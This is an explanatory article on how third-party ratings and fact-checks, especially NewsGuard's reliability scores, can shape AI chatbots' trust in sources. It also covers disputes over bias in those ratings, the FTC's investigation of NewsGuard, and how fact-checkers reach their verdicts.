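# How third-party ratings and fact-checks become built-in judgments in AI models

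## Outside raters and the routes by which their verdicts reach a model

An outside rater is any organisation or community, independent of the AI developer, that publishes judgments on whether claims, sources or groups deserve trust. Fact-checkers mark claims as true or false, companies score news sites for reliability, and volunteer editors at Wikipedia keep a list of sources they consider good or bad. Each of these judgments is a verdict, such as "mostly false", "generally unreliable" or a score of 20 out of 100. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which repeats verdicts or comes from people who acted on them. Developers can also supply verdicts to a model on purpose. Either way, a chatbot may favour one source over another for reasons that its users cannot see and its developer may not know.

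Suppose a voter in Michigan asks a chatbot, "Is the Kalamazoo Beacon a trustworthy news site?" In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, NPR's Huo (2026) found that the Beacon, a real site, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. NPR asked 37 such questions in October 2026, and 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited the Beacon's network of sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's Gemini cited none of those sites.

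An answer to the voter, whether trusting or distrusting, probably would not come from a rating of the Beacon. The site's unknown operator set it up on September 15, about five weeks before the test, so raters had little time to score it and developers had little time to train on it. A trusting answer would more likely rest on whatever the chatbot fetched from the web then, and the operator had labelled the Beacon's articles as news in the site's code. A distrusting answer could come from a search engine that had already demoted the site. Google told NPR that its AI features build on its search rankings, which it designs to block spam. If the site were five years old, a distrusting answer could also come from a ratings company's low score, a fact-check of one of its stories, or thousands of pages by people who had read those and avoided the site.

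### Who the raters are

News-outlet raters judge whole publications. The main commercial one is NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Another is Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for political lean and credibility. Fact-checkers such as Full Fact in Britain mostly judge single claims. Wikipedia's editors judge sources to decide what an article may cite.

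Other raters judge groups and companies. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil-rights nonprofit, has published an annual census of what it calls hate groups since 1990. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and ESG agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance conduct. Credit and ESG ratings have little to do with news, but they are a useful comparison because economists have measured how much ESG agencies disagree and why.

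Raters also rate each other. Media Bias/Fact Check says in *Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC)* that the SPLC uses emotionally loaded headlines and mostly favours the left, but applies its method for designating groups consistently to both sides.

### Facts and choices in a verdict

Each of these verdicts is partly checkable. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria, some of which involve simple facts, such as whether a site names its owner or has published a correction in the past year. Others require judgment, including the most heavily weighted one, which concerns false content at a level that, "in NewsGuard's judgment", signals a clear disregard for accuracy.

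A site's score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Avoiding false content is worth 22 points and gathering information responsibly is worth 18, so a site that failed both and passed everything else would score 60, which falls in the band "Credible with Exceptions". A site with no known falsehoods that publishes no corrections (12.5 points), mixes news with opinion (12.5), and hides its owner (7.5), editors (5) and writers (5) would score 57.5 and land in "Proceed with Caution". Few real sites will fit either profile exactly, but different weights could reverse the order of these two even if the findings of fact stayed the same.

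The cut-off is also a choice. NewsGuard used to mark sites green if they scored 60 or above and red if they scored lower, so those two imaginary sites would have received different colours. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the score alone would replace the colours and that the scoring method would stay the same.

The choice of criteria also affects which kinds of site score badly. A researcher at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, explained that smaller, strongly partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency measures. NewsGuard scores sites on both, so these sites get lower ratings. The researcher calls their trustworthiness "objectively lower", which is fair if one accepts the criteria.

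Hate-group designations involve more of this. The SPLC's *Methodology* (2020) defines a hate group as an organisation whose beliefs or practices "attack or malign an entire class of people", typically for characteristics they cannot change. The definition does not require violence. The SPLC counted 940 groups active in 2019. It excluded groups that seemed to exist only online and racist prison gangs, whose aims it considered mainly criminal, and it counted each chapter of a larger organisation separately. The SPLC gives a reason for each decision (it counts chapters because their number indicates reach), but different decisions would produce a different total from the same observations. A reference work published by ABC-CLIO notes that finding and defining hate groups "is not exactly a science".

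The evidence on ESG ratings suggests that raters differ over facts as well as values. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six prominent agencies and split their disagreement into three parts: scope (which attributes an agency looks at), measurement (how it gauges a given attribute) and weight (how much each attribute counts). Measurement, which looks like the most factual part, accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced its measurement of specific categories, so an analyst who already thinks well of a company seems to find its labour record better too.

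Credit ratings can be checked against outcomes, since borrowers eventually repay or default. Berg (2025), in a later article with the same title, notes that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome and expects the disagreement to persist. Reliability scores for news sites are closer to ESG ratings in this respect, although news raters agree with one another rather well. The Complexity Science Hub cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues showing that NewsGuard's ratings align with those of other fact-checking bodies. This agreement suggests the scores are not arbitrary, but it could also mean that the raters share a professional idea of good journalism, which is partly a value judgment.

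### How a model learns and looks things up

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting them. The model receives a passage from a huge collection of text, the corpus, and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make that continuation slightly more likely. After a great many repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and associations. If writers in the corpus often follow an outlet's name with the words "a conspiracy site", the model becomes likely to do the same.

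In post-training, which comes next, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or other models grade its attempts, and adjusts the weights again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A chatbot gets much of its manner at this stage, including how readily it expresses doubt about a claim or adds a warning.

Retrieval happens while the model is answering. Software runs a search, often of the web, and places the documents it finds in the model's input next to the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a retrieved document can completely change one answer and have no effect on the next conversation.

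### Five routes

The most direct route is text that states the verdict. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its judgment of the SPLC on the web in ordinary English, and news stories and encyclopedia entries repeat judgments like it. Pretraining on such pages changes a model's weights, and the model can later reproduce the judgment with or without the rater's name. Outsiders can seldom confirm that a given model trained on a particular page, since leading developers rarely publish their corpora. Even when a corpus is open, searching it may not show where a model's judgment came from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (2026) searched ten widely used corpora to see how often the names of news sources occur together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts were not enough to explain which sources the models preferred. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which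 a model just counts how often a source is praised, though writers can praise a source without using that phrase.

Text by people who followed a verdict is much harder to trace. Some companies used the SPLC's list to vet charities for their giving programmes. A listed charity would drop out of the programme and the pages describing it, and nobody would need to write down why. Similarly, an editor who believes a site's low reliability score stops linking to it. Pretraining on the resulting text changes the model's weights, but an outsider has almost nothing to inspect because the evidence is what people left out. This is an inference from how pretraining works, and the lack of evidence also makes it hard to test. *Companies scrap SPLC's 'hate groups' corporate-giving screening tool* (Cathell, 2026) reported in October that major corporations had stopped using the list this way, but what they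 and others wrote while the practice lasted may remain in corpora. The SPLC still publishes its list, which included 33 hate and anti-government groups in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama in 2025, according to *SPLC's latest 'Year in Hate' report details shift 'From Extreme to Establishment'* (Riley, 2026).

Developers also filter data before pretraining. They may use a blocklist, which removes documents that contain certain words or come from certain sites, or a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can drop the low-scoring ones. If either follows a rater's verdict against a site, the model never trains on that site's own text. This changes the model's weights, but the effect on its trust in the site is not obvious. The model may learn about the site only from its critics, or it may learn nothing about the site and treat it like any other unfamiliar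 source. Outsiders can examine a filter if the developer publishes it, but otherwise they mostly have to guess.

In post-training, a verdict can serve as a label. A developer might take a fact-checker's list of false claims, write questions about them and reward answers that reject the claims. Or it might tell graders to mark down any answer that relies on a low-scoring site. Labels change the model's weights, and they do so more directly than a stray web page because the grading targets the chatbot's behaviour. Outsiders normally see neither the labels nor the instructions to graders, but they do know that ratings are for sale. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article critical of NewsGuard, reported that the company announced in February 2023 that it would license its scores to AI companies in "machine-readable" form. But "helping to program" could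 describe a filter, a label or a list for use in retrieval, and outsiders cannot tell from an offer for sale which of these a buyer chose.

Ratings used during retrieval don't change the model's weights. Software checks each search result against a rater's list and then drops it, moves it down or attaches a note. NewsGuard's own chatbot uses ratings this way. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it answers only from about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable. NewsGuard advertises this rule, but with a general-purpose chatbot, outsiders can see the citations and have to guess what the search system left out. Gemini's avoidance of the Beacon and its sister sites is consistent with Google's account of its rankings, but NPR asked each system each question only once, and a chatbot's answers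 can vary from run to run.

Retrieval is also the only one of these routes that can give a model a fact-check published this morning, because the developer fixed the model's weights months ago. Even so, the fact-check may still not reach the model. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles on them.

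NewsGuard also sells a browser extension, at $4.95 a month, that displays its scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). This is not a sixth route, because the extension shows the scores to the reader without building a warning into the chatbot.

### Source priors and inherited verdicts

A source prior is how much a model trusts a source before it weighs what the source says in a particular case. Experiments show that models have such priors. *Whose Facts Win* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to different types of source. The models ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals, and their rankings were similar. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* found that swapping the outlet names on news stories was enough to change which stories a model selected.

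An inherited verdict is a source prior, or a belief about a claim, that a model has because an outside rater's verdict shaped its training. A score that software looks up during retrieval does not count, however much it changes the answer. It is hard to establish that a rater's verdict caused a model's judgment. A preference for governments over individuals could come from ordinary writing, which often defers to institutions. And when a model's ranking of outlets matches a rater's, the two may have a common cause. An outlet that prints falsehoods gets a low score from the rater and criticism from many others, and the model could have learned from that criticism.

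*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, compares the models' trust in news brands with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. It calls those ratings contested and treats the correlation as a sign of alignment with one professional standard, without assuming that the standard is right. The correlation also doesn't show where the models' trust came from.

Citation counts are even weaker evidence. Novaknown reports that when NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on election questions in 2026, left-leaning lookalikes of local news sites appeared in 36.3% of the 168 answers, compared with 11.9% for right-leaning ones. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in the period, so the gap may reflect how many left-leaning pages there were to find rather than a political preference in the models.

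A developer may choose the verdicts that reach its model or absorb them without knowing it. When a company licenses scores, adopts a site list or writes a grading rule, someone there can name the rater, defend the choice and reverse it. Nobody chooses the verdicts that come in with ordinary web text, and the developer, much like an outsider, may discover them only by testing the finished model.

Many cases fall in between. A developer that downloads a corpus that someone else has filtered, or uses an existing model to grade answers, also takes on whatever verdicts went into that tool. It could truthfully say that it never licensed any rater's scores, yet its model might have inherited them.

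## NewsGuard's reliability scores and their sale to AI companies

Steven Brill, a journalist, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, launched NewsGuard in 2018. The company now rates about 35,000 sources and offers its ratings for sale to AI companies. It publishes its scoring method in detail, but its ratings are harder to trace into AI models than their sale would suggest. It does not disclose its clients, and its statements over the years about AI companies' use of the scores are not entirely consistent.

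### How nine findings become one score

A NewsGuard analyst checks a site against nine criteria and writes a "Nutrition Label", a report that explains each finding. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard tries to get a comment from its publisher. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. For each criterion the site gets all the points or none:

| Criterion (April 2026 version) | Points |
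|---|---|
| Avoids false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
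| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

The top five rows cover credibility and are worth 75 points in total, while the other four cover transparency and are worth 25. NewsGuard concedes that giving either all or none of the points for each criterion can make scores less precise, but it considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. A site also gets full points for any criterion that doesn't apply to it, so a site with no advertising gets 7.5 points for labelling advertising clearly.

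NewsGuard gives the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, a score of 80 out of 100, in the band "Generally Credible". According to Sibarium, a reporter at the site, NewsGuard deducted 7.5 points because the Free Beacon names its owner on its terms-of-service page, which NewsGuard's rules treat as too obscure a place. It deducted the other 12.5 points under its criterion on news and opinion, because it found that the site advances a conservative perspective without disclosing it.

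Anyone can check the ownership finding by looking at the site. The opinion finding is easier to dispute, because the Free Beacon tells readers that it "covers the enemies of freedom the way the mainstream media won't", and many would infer from this that it has a point of view. If NewsGuard had accepted that line as disclosure, the score would be 92.5.

The criteria also overlap, so a site can lose points more than once for the same kind of failing. NewsGuard lists failing the 22-point criterion on false content as a possible reason to fail the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting. A site can lose another 12.5 points for leaving significant falsehoods uncorrected and 10 for putting them in headlines. A site that did all of this would lose 62.5 points and fall in the lowest band even if it met every other criterion. That may be a reasonable way to treat a site that keeps publishing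 falsehoods, but it means the judgment about whether false content has reached a "significant level" can affect the score by much more than 22 points.

### Why China Daily outscores Newsmax

Sibarium mainly criticized NewsGuard for giving China Daily, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, 44.5 points while giving Newsmax, a conservative American outlet, 20. China Global Television Network, another state outlet, also has 44.5. Among American conservative sites, the Daily Wire has 49.5, One America News Network 22.5 and The Federalist 17.5.

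The published weights show that the 22-point criterion accounts for most of the gap between the scores of 44.5 and 20. The seven smaller criteria are all worth multiples of 2.5 points, so a score of 44.5 requires passing the 22-point criterion, failing the 18-point one and earning 22.5 points from the smaller ones. A score of 20 requires failing both large criteria, because 20 is less than 22, and passing the 18-point one would leave 2 points that no smaller criterion can supply.

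| | China Daily | Newsmax |
|---|---|---|
| False content (22) | 22 | 0 |
| Responsible reporting (18) | 0 | 0 |
| Seven smaller criteria together (60) | 22.5 | 20 |
| Total | 44.5 | 20 |

The two sites did about equally badly on everything except the criterion on false content. The totals don't show how many of the points on the smaller criteria came from disclosure. China Daily's other 22.5 points could come from good headlines, a named owner and named editors (10 + 7.5 + 5), or from corrections and headlines (12.5 + 10). Either way, disclosure explains very little of the difference between the two totals. Newsmax would have 42 points if it had passed on false content, still slightly behind China Daily. If China Daily had failed that criterion, it would have 22.5 points, and the comparison would have been much less newsworthy.

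The argument is about one pass-or-fail decision. NewsGuard passed China Daily even though it notes that the site has "published misleading and unsubstantiated content advancing the views of the Chinese government", partly by denying abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. It failed Newsmax over claims about health, US politics and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. One of its more recent examples was an interview about the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis, in which a public safety consultant concluded from video that Good had been driving straight at an immigration agent. Analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* contradicted that.

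Critics see the outcome as evidence that the criterion is too loosely defined to trust. Sibarium points out that NewsGuard does not define the "important topics" on which a site must not mislead its readers. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, asks who gets to decide what is reliable. Mike Benz, who runs a nonprofit opposed to online censorship, fears that one biased company could control which sources AI uses.

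Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, replied that China Daily had not published false claims often enough to fail, while Newsmax had. He called the comparison cherry-picked because Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily. Fox News also scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC. NewsGuard warns readers that China Daily "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy".

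These replies deal fairly well with the charge that NewsGuard marks outlets down simply for being conservative, but less well with the problem of rating a state-controlled press at all. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, so a government that suppresses evidence can keep its newspapers' count of false claims low. Skibinski conceded this but said the alternative was to guess. Hamilton would rather NewsGuard did not rate Chinese outlets.

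NewsGuard's criterion also covers "egregiously misleading" content, including stories that leave out overwhelming evidence on the other side, so it could probably have failed China Daily under its existing rules. It judged that the site had not published such content often enough. The score of 44.5 therefore measures how often NewsGuard can show an outlet to be wrong or badly misleading, which is useful to know but is not quite the same as how much a reader should trust the outlet about Xinjiang.

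NewsGuard's labels can contain mistakes too. In its label for the Free Beacon, NewsGuard used to say that the site had occasionally published false or egregiously misleading information. The only example it gave was a 2024 article about a partnership between the medical-records company Epic and Vot-ER, a nonprofit that helps doctors register patients to vote. NewsGuard attributed the claim to an April Fools' joke. Sibarium found pages on the website of Vot-ER's parent organisation that described the partnership, and Skibinski agreed to remove the example, though he did not accept that the article was right. The example had not affected the score, but a model already trained on the old label would not have received the correction.

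### What is for sale

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, NewsGuard launched "NewsGuard for AI" under the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data" (NewsGuard, 2023). It offered NewsGuard's scores for outlets and Misinformation Fingerprints, a machine-readable catalogue of false claims circulating in the news.

NewsGuard suggested several uses for its scores. Developers could use the data "during supervised learning", meaning as labels in post-training. If they marked enough answers as correct for relying on high-scoring sites, a model might come to prefer those sites without ever looking up a score. The developers would then have deliberately built NewsGuard's judgments into the model. NewsGuard also proposed that chatbots display its scores next to their citations.

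By the end of 2023, NewsGuard's pitch was more specific. *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data* (McCoole, 2023), a post on the company's website, described using the scores to fine-tune models (train them a little further) so that they cite trustworthy sources and treat untrustworthy ones differently. Developers could use the catalogue of false claims for "post-processing guardrails", software that checks an answer after the model has written it and blocks it if it repeats a listed claim. A guardrail can completely change what a user sees on a given topic, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

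NewsGuard's current sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers ratings of 35,000 sources for use in "model training and RAG processes". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved material. The catalogue is now a continuously updated feed that records how each claim appears in text, images, audio and video. NewsGuard also sells tests in which its analysts try to get a client's model to repeat false claims.

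Such tests have been part of the sales pitch from the start. According to the 2023 announcement, ChatGPT produced false or misleading claims in response to 80 of 100 prompts. NewsGuard had based the prompts on its own catalogue of falsehoods, so the figure measures how ChatGPT handled topics chosen to trip it up. Ordinary users would have met false claims much less often. The test is still a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but NewsGuard was also selling a remedy for them.

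### Who has used the data, and how

Skibinski gave Sibarium a much more modest account of the business. He said "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites". The AI industry had used NewsGuard's data only through a product called FailSafe for AI, which covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, he said, though AI companies were welcome to license the rest.

This is compatible with the sales page, since a company can advertise a use that nobody has paid for. It is harder to reconcile with McCoole's post, which named Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, as the first to gain access to "this trust data". In context, the phrase seems to mean both the source ratings and the debunked claims. Perhaps Copilot received only a limited set and McCoole described it loosely, or perhaps Skibinski meant only current customers.

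Copilot is nonetheless the best-documented case of a major chatbot receiving NewsGuard's data, although the documentation comes from NewsGuard itself and does not show how Copilot used the data. Microsoft told Sibarium that it does not use NewsGuard data to train its models. If that was also true in 2023, Copilot must have used the data during retrieval, in a guardrail or for display, none of which would build NewsGuard's judgments into the model itself.

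Microsoft itself describes a different use on its support pages. Search Coach, a tool that teaches students to search the web, shows NewsGuard's ratings on the results page, and students can click on a rating to see which criteria the site passed. The ratings are displayed to the user, as they are in NewsGuard's browser extension.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also told Sibarium that it does not train on NewsGuard data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond, which is weak evidence of whether they use the data. No developer appears to have confirmed using the scores in training.

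If Skibinski is right about FailSafe, its customers would get NewsGuard's warnings about Chinese state media but nothing about Newsmax, so the comparison between China Daily and Newsmax has probably not reached any model through a licence. Training on that data might lead a model to rate China Daily as unreliable, but how it rates Newsmax would depend on other training. Sibarium claims that a model trained on NewsGuard's ratings would rank many American sources below Chinese propaganda. That would apply only to a model trained on the full set of ratings, and only if the developer preserved the exact order of the scores.

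According to NewsGuard, its own chatbot excludes any site that scores below 60, promotes provably false claims or belongs to a hostile foreign power. China Daily, Newsmax and the Daily Wire all score below 60, so the chatbot excludes all three, despite the 24.5-point gap between China Daily and Newsmax. The chatbot also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 false claims and cites NewsGuard's debunking when one of them comes up. According to Abu-Fadel, it shares revenue with the publishers it cites. A site just under 60 therefore has a financial reason, as well as a reputational one, to meet a criterion worth 5 points.

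The companies deny using the scores deliberately, but a model can still learn them by accident. Sibarium's article, on an open web page, gives the scores of seven of the outlets whose ratings it criticises, including the one that published it. A developer that trains on web text may well pick up these scores along with the objections to them, though nobody has shown that this happened.

### Whether the scores are politically biased

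Critics also argue that NewsGuard favours the left overall. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, Vazquez (2023) reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who donated to Republicans.

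The donations are a reason to look for bias. Bias could produce the gap in scores, but so could right-leaning outlets in the sample publishing more false claims or correcting fewer of them. An average can't separate these explanations, and it depends heavily on which outlets the critic included and how the critic sorted them into left and right. Making progress would require someone else to judge the same outlets.

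Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. They also combined ratings to give each of 11,520 sites a single score. Since no rater covers every site, they estimated the missing ratings from the ones they had, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the dimension along which the ratings vary most.

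Such agreement among raters is evidence that their scores aren't arbitrary, but it isn't evidence against a shared bias, which can itself increase agreement.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose two raters score a large number of sites. Each score is the site's true quality plus the rater's own random error. The correlation between the two raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, is then

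correlation = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (a measure of spread) of whatever the raters have in common, and E is the variance of each rater's own error. If true quality has a variance of 400 and the errors a variance of 100, the correlation is 400/500, or 0.80. Now suppose both raters take 20 points off the same half of the sites for political reasons unrelated to quality. That deduction has a variance of 100, and because the raters share it, it adds to V. The correlation rises to 500/600, or about 0.83. Someone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the ratings had improved.

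Merging ratings has the same limitation, because it averages out raters' individual errors but keeps whatever they share. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* follows the approach of Lin and colleagues, merging published evaluations by academics, media professionals and civil society groups to cover 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. Merging also makes scores harder to trace. A developer that filtered its data with a merged list would be relying on many organisations' verdicts, and a publisher with a bad score would struggle to find out whom to complain to.

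Asking people outside the profession is a better test of shared professional bias. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Conservatives shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality, and even when all the judges were Republicans.

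That is hard to explain if the asymmetry only reflects the bias of left-leaning experts. But it does not show that any particular score is correct. The study was about what people shared, and a panel of Republicans can agree that conservative users link to worse sites on the whole without having a view on whether Newsmax deserves 20 points or 42. Ordinary people may also judge many sites by reputation, since few of them will have read an obscure outlet closely enough to know whether it publishes corrections.

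The evidence suggests that much of the gap in scores between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets reflects a real difference in reliability, but NewsGuard could still be unfair to some outlets. Any such unfairness would also matter for AI research, because researchers check models' ratings against NewsGuard's scores, and a model that shares NewsGuard's biases will look accurate.

### The dispute with the US government

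The US government's case against NewsGuard is about advertising. Companies pay for "brand safety" services to keep their ads away from content that might embarrass them. Some use NewsGuard's ratings for this, so a low score can cost a site revenue.

In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telecoms regulator, wrote to technology companies about NewsGuard's ratings. He accused NewsGuard of being part of a "censorship cartel", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. He also made the complaint about Chinese propaganda that Sibarium repeated in 2026. He questioned whether a platform that relied on NewsGuard was acting in "good faith" under Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability when they moderate content.

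That same month Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote on X that NewsGuard and another rater, the Global Disinformation Index, had "led collusive ad-boycotts". Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. On May 20 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered everything since January 2018, including NewsGuard's methods, its customers and its communications with them.

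Ferguson explained the theory behind the demand in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. An advertiser may avoid any publisher it likes, but competitors that agree to avoid the same publishers may be breaking antitrust law. The FTC suspected that advertisers or their agencies had used shared lists of unsuitable sites to coordinate, and it sent similar demands to a total of seventeen organisations. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which firmly sides with NewsGuard, quotes the company's legal complaint. NewsGuard considered itself an unlikely conspirator, and the complaint puts its share of the brand-safety market below 0.1%. It also objects that the demand covered reporters' notes and sources.

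Meanwhile the FTC was reviewing a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. It approved the deal in June 2025 on condition that the merged company make no agreements with others to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. The FTC (2025) revised the order in September after a public comment period. Newsmax and others had argued that the original wording might not work. The new definition of viewpoints included views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which broadly describes what NewsGuard sells. NewsGuard says this effectively stops Omnicom from using its services. Ferguson answers that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to any company of its type.

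NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages of documents, and in January 2026 FTC staff narrowed what remained of the demand. The next day NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel it. On February 6, before the FTC had answered, NewsGuard sued in federal court in Washington, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. It argued that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its journalism, and the Fourth by conducting an unreasonable search. Brill told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company was apolitical, but that in any case "we have a constitutional right to be biased". The legal point is sound, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to train a model on the scores.

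The FTC rejected NewsGuard's request in March in an order by Ferguson, who argued that the investigation was too broad to have singled NewsGuard out, that the costs were those of any investigation, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. NewsGuard had said that its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. The seventeen demands give some support to Ferguson's first argument, but they went to other raters and advocacy groups as well as advertising agencies, so the list would also fit a campaign against organisations that criticise news outlets. Ferguson was also partly judging the significance of his own public statements, which NewsGuard had offered as evidence of the motive for the investigation.

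On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states filed and settled a case against three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's American business, runs for ten years. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The order bars it from using lists or ratings based on a third party's journalistic standards to place ads, unless an advertiser expressly tells it to, and from offering one client's list to another. NewsGuard can still sell to individual advertisers, but it has lost the chance to have an agency apply its ratings to all clients by default. The order covers only the buying of advertising, so AI developers can still license the same scores. The FTC has separately proposed a statement on AI accuracy.

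Within days the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reported that NewsGuard would keep fighting the Omnicom condition. NewsGuard told the court that the settlements had made matters worse by cutting it off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied it a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC during the case. NewsGuard's lawyer said the company had been turned down because it had not shown irreparable harm. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again, and the company appealed at once.

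Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog also targeted in the investigation, had persuaded a different judge in the same court to block the FTC's demand for its records because the demand was probably retaliatory. Media Matters could point to a particular article, a 2023 report about advertisements appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. In the NewsGuard order, Ferguson stressed that NewsGuard has not identified any specific work that provoked the FTC. The FTC has appealed the Media Matters ruling as well.

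On June 30 the FTC and the same eight states brought a similar case against Havas, which agreed to a similar order that the court has since approved. The FTC said all of the "Big Six" advertising agencies were now under such orders. By then NewsGuard had filed its appeal brief, which argued, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026), that the FTC was restricting the company's speech by imposing a financial burden on its business.

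The appeals court heard the case in early October 2026. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what kind of harm the investigation and merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

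## Fact-checkers' verdicts and the Missouri inquiry into chatbots

NewsGuard sells its scores, but fact-checkers publish most of their verdicts free on the open web, with short labels that software can easily collect. These verdicts can therefore reach a model without anyone buying them.

### How a fact-check is made

The best-studied American fact-checkers are PolitiFact, Snopes and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from True to "Pants on Fire", and Snopes has examined rumours since 1994. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* divides the work into choosing a topic, researching it, writing the article and reaching a verdict.

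Fact-checkers need a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "taxes rose by 20%" rather than "taxes are too high". They also look for claims that matter and sound doubtful. In *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, Haas described a semester at PolitiFact in 2018 and found that choosing a claim took more than "snatching a quote out of a Sunday show transcript".

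This produces a very lopsided sample. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim as true or mostly true. A politician's share of False ratings is therefore weak evidence of how often that politician lies. A model trained on the labels could also learn that any claim a fact-checker has checked is probably false. That guess would usually be right, but it wouldn't be based on the evidence about the claim.

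The reporter then asks the speaker for a source, looks for records and data, and interviews experts. At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that trains fact-checkers, called rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' judgment may shift gradually. If it does, "Half True" may mean something slightly different in 2020 than in 2010, but a model's training data from both years would contain the same label.

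In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made a broader objection. They argued that fact-checkers have no sampling rule for choosing claims, sometimes split one statement into several or merge several into one, and rate predictions and claims about causes as if they were simple facts. Suppose a senator says that a tax cut created a million jobs. A checker can look up how many jobs the economy added, but estimating how many it would have added without the cut requires an economic model. Economists disagree about which model to use, so a rating of False would present a political dispute as a factual error.

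Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, replied in 2015 that many of Uscinski and Butler's examples came from organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, so the two had a sampling problem of their own. They also hadn't measured how common the faults were. Amazeen used political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections to offer evidence that checkers reach consistent verdicts.

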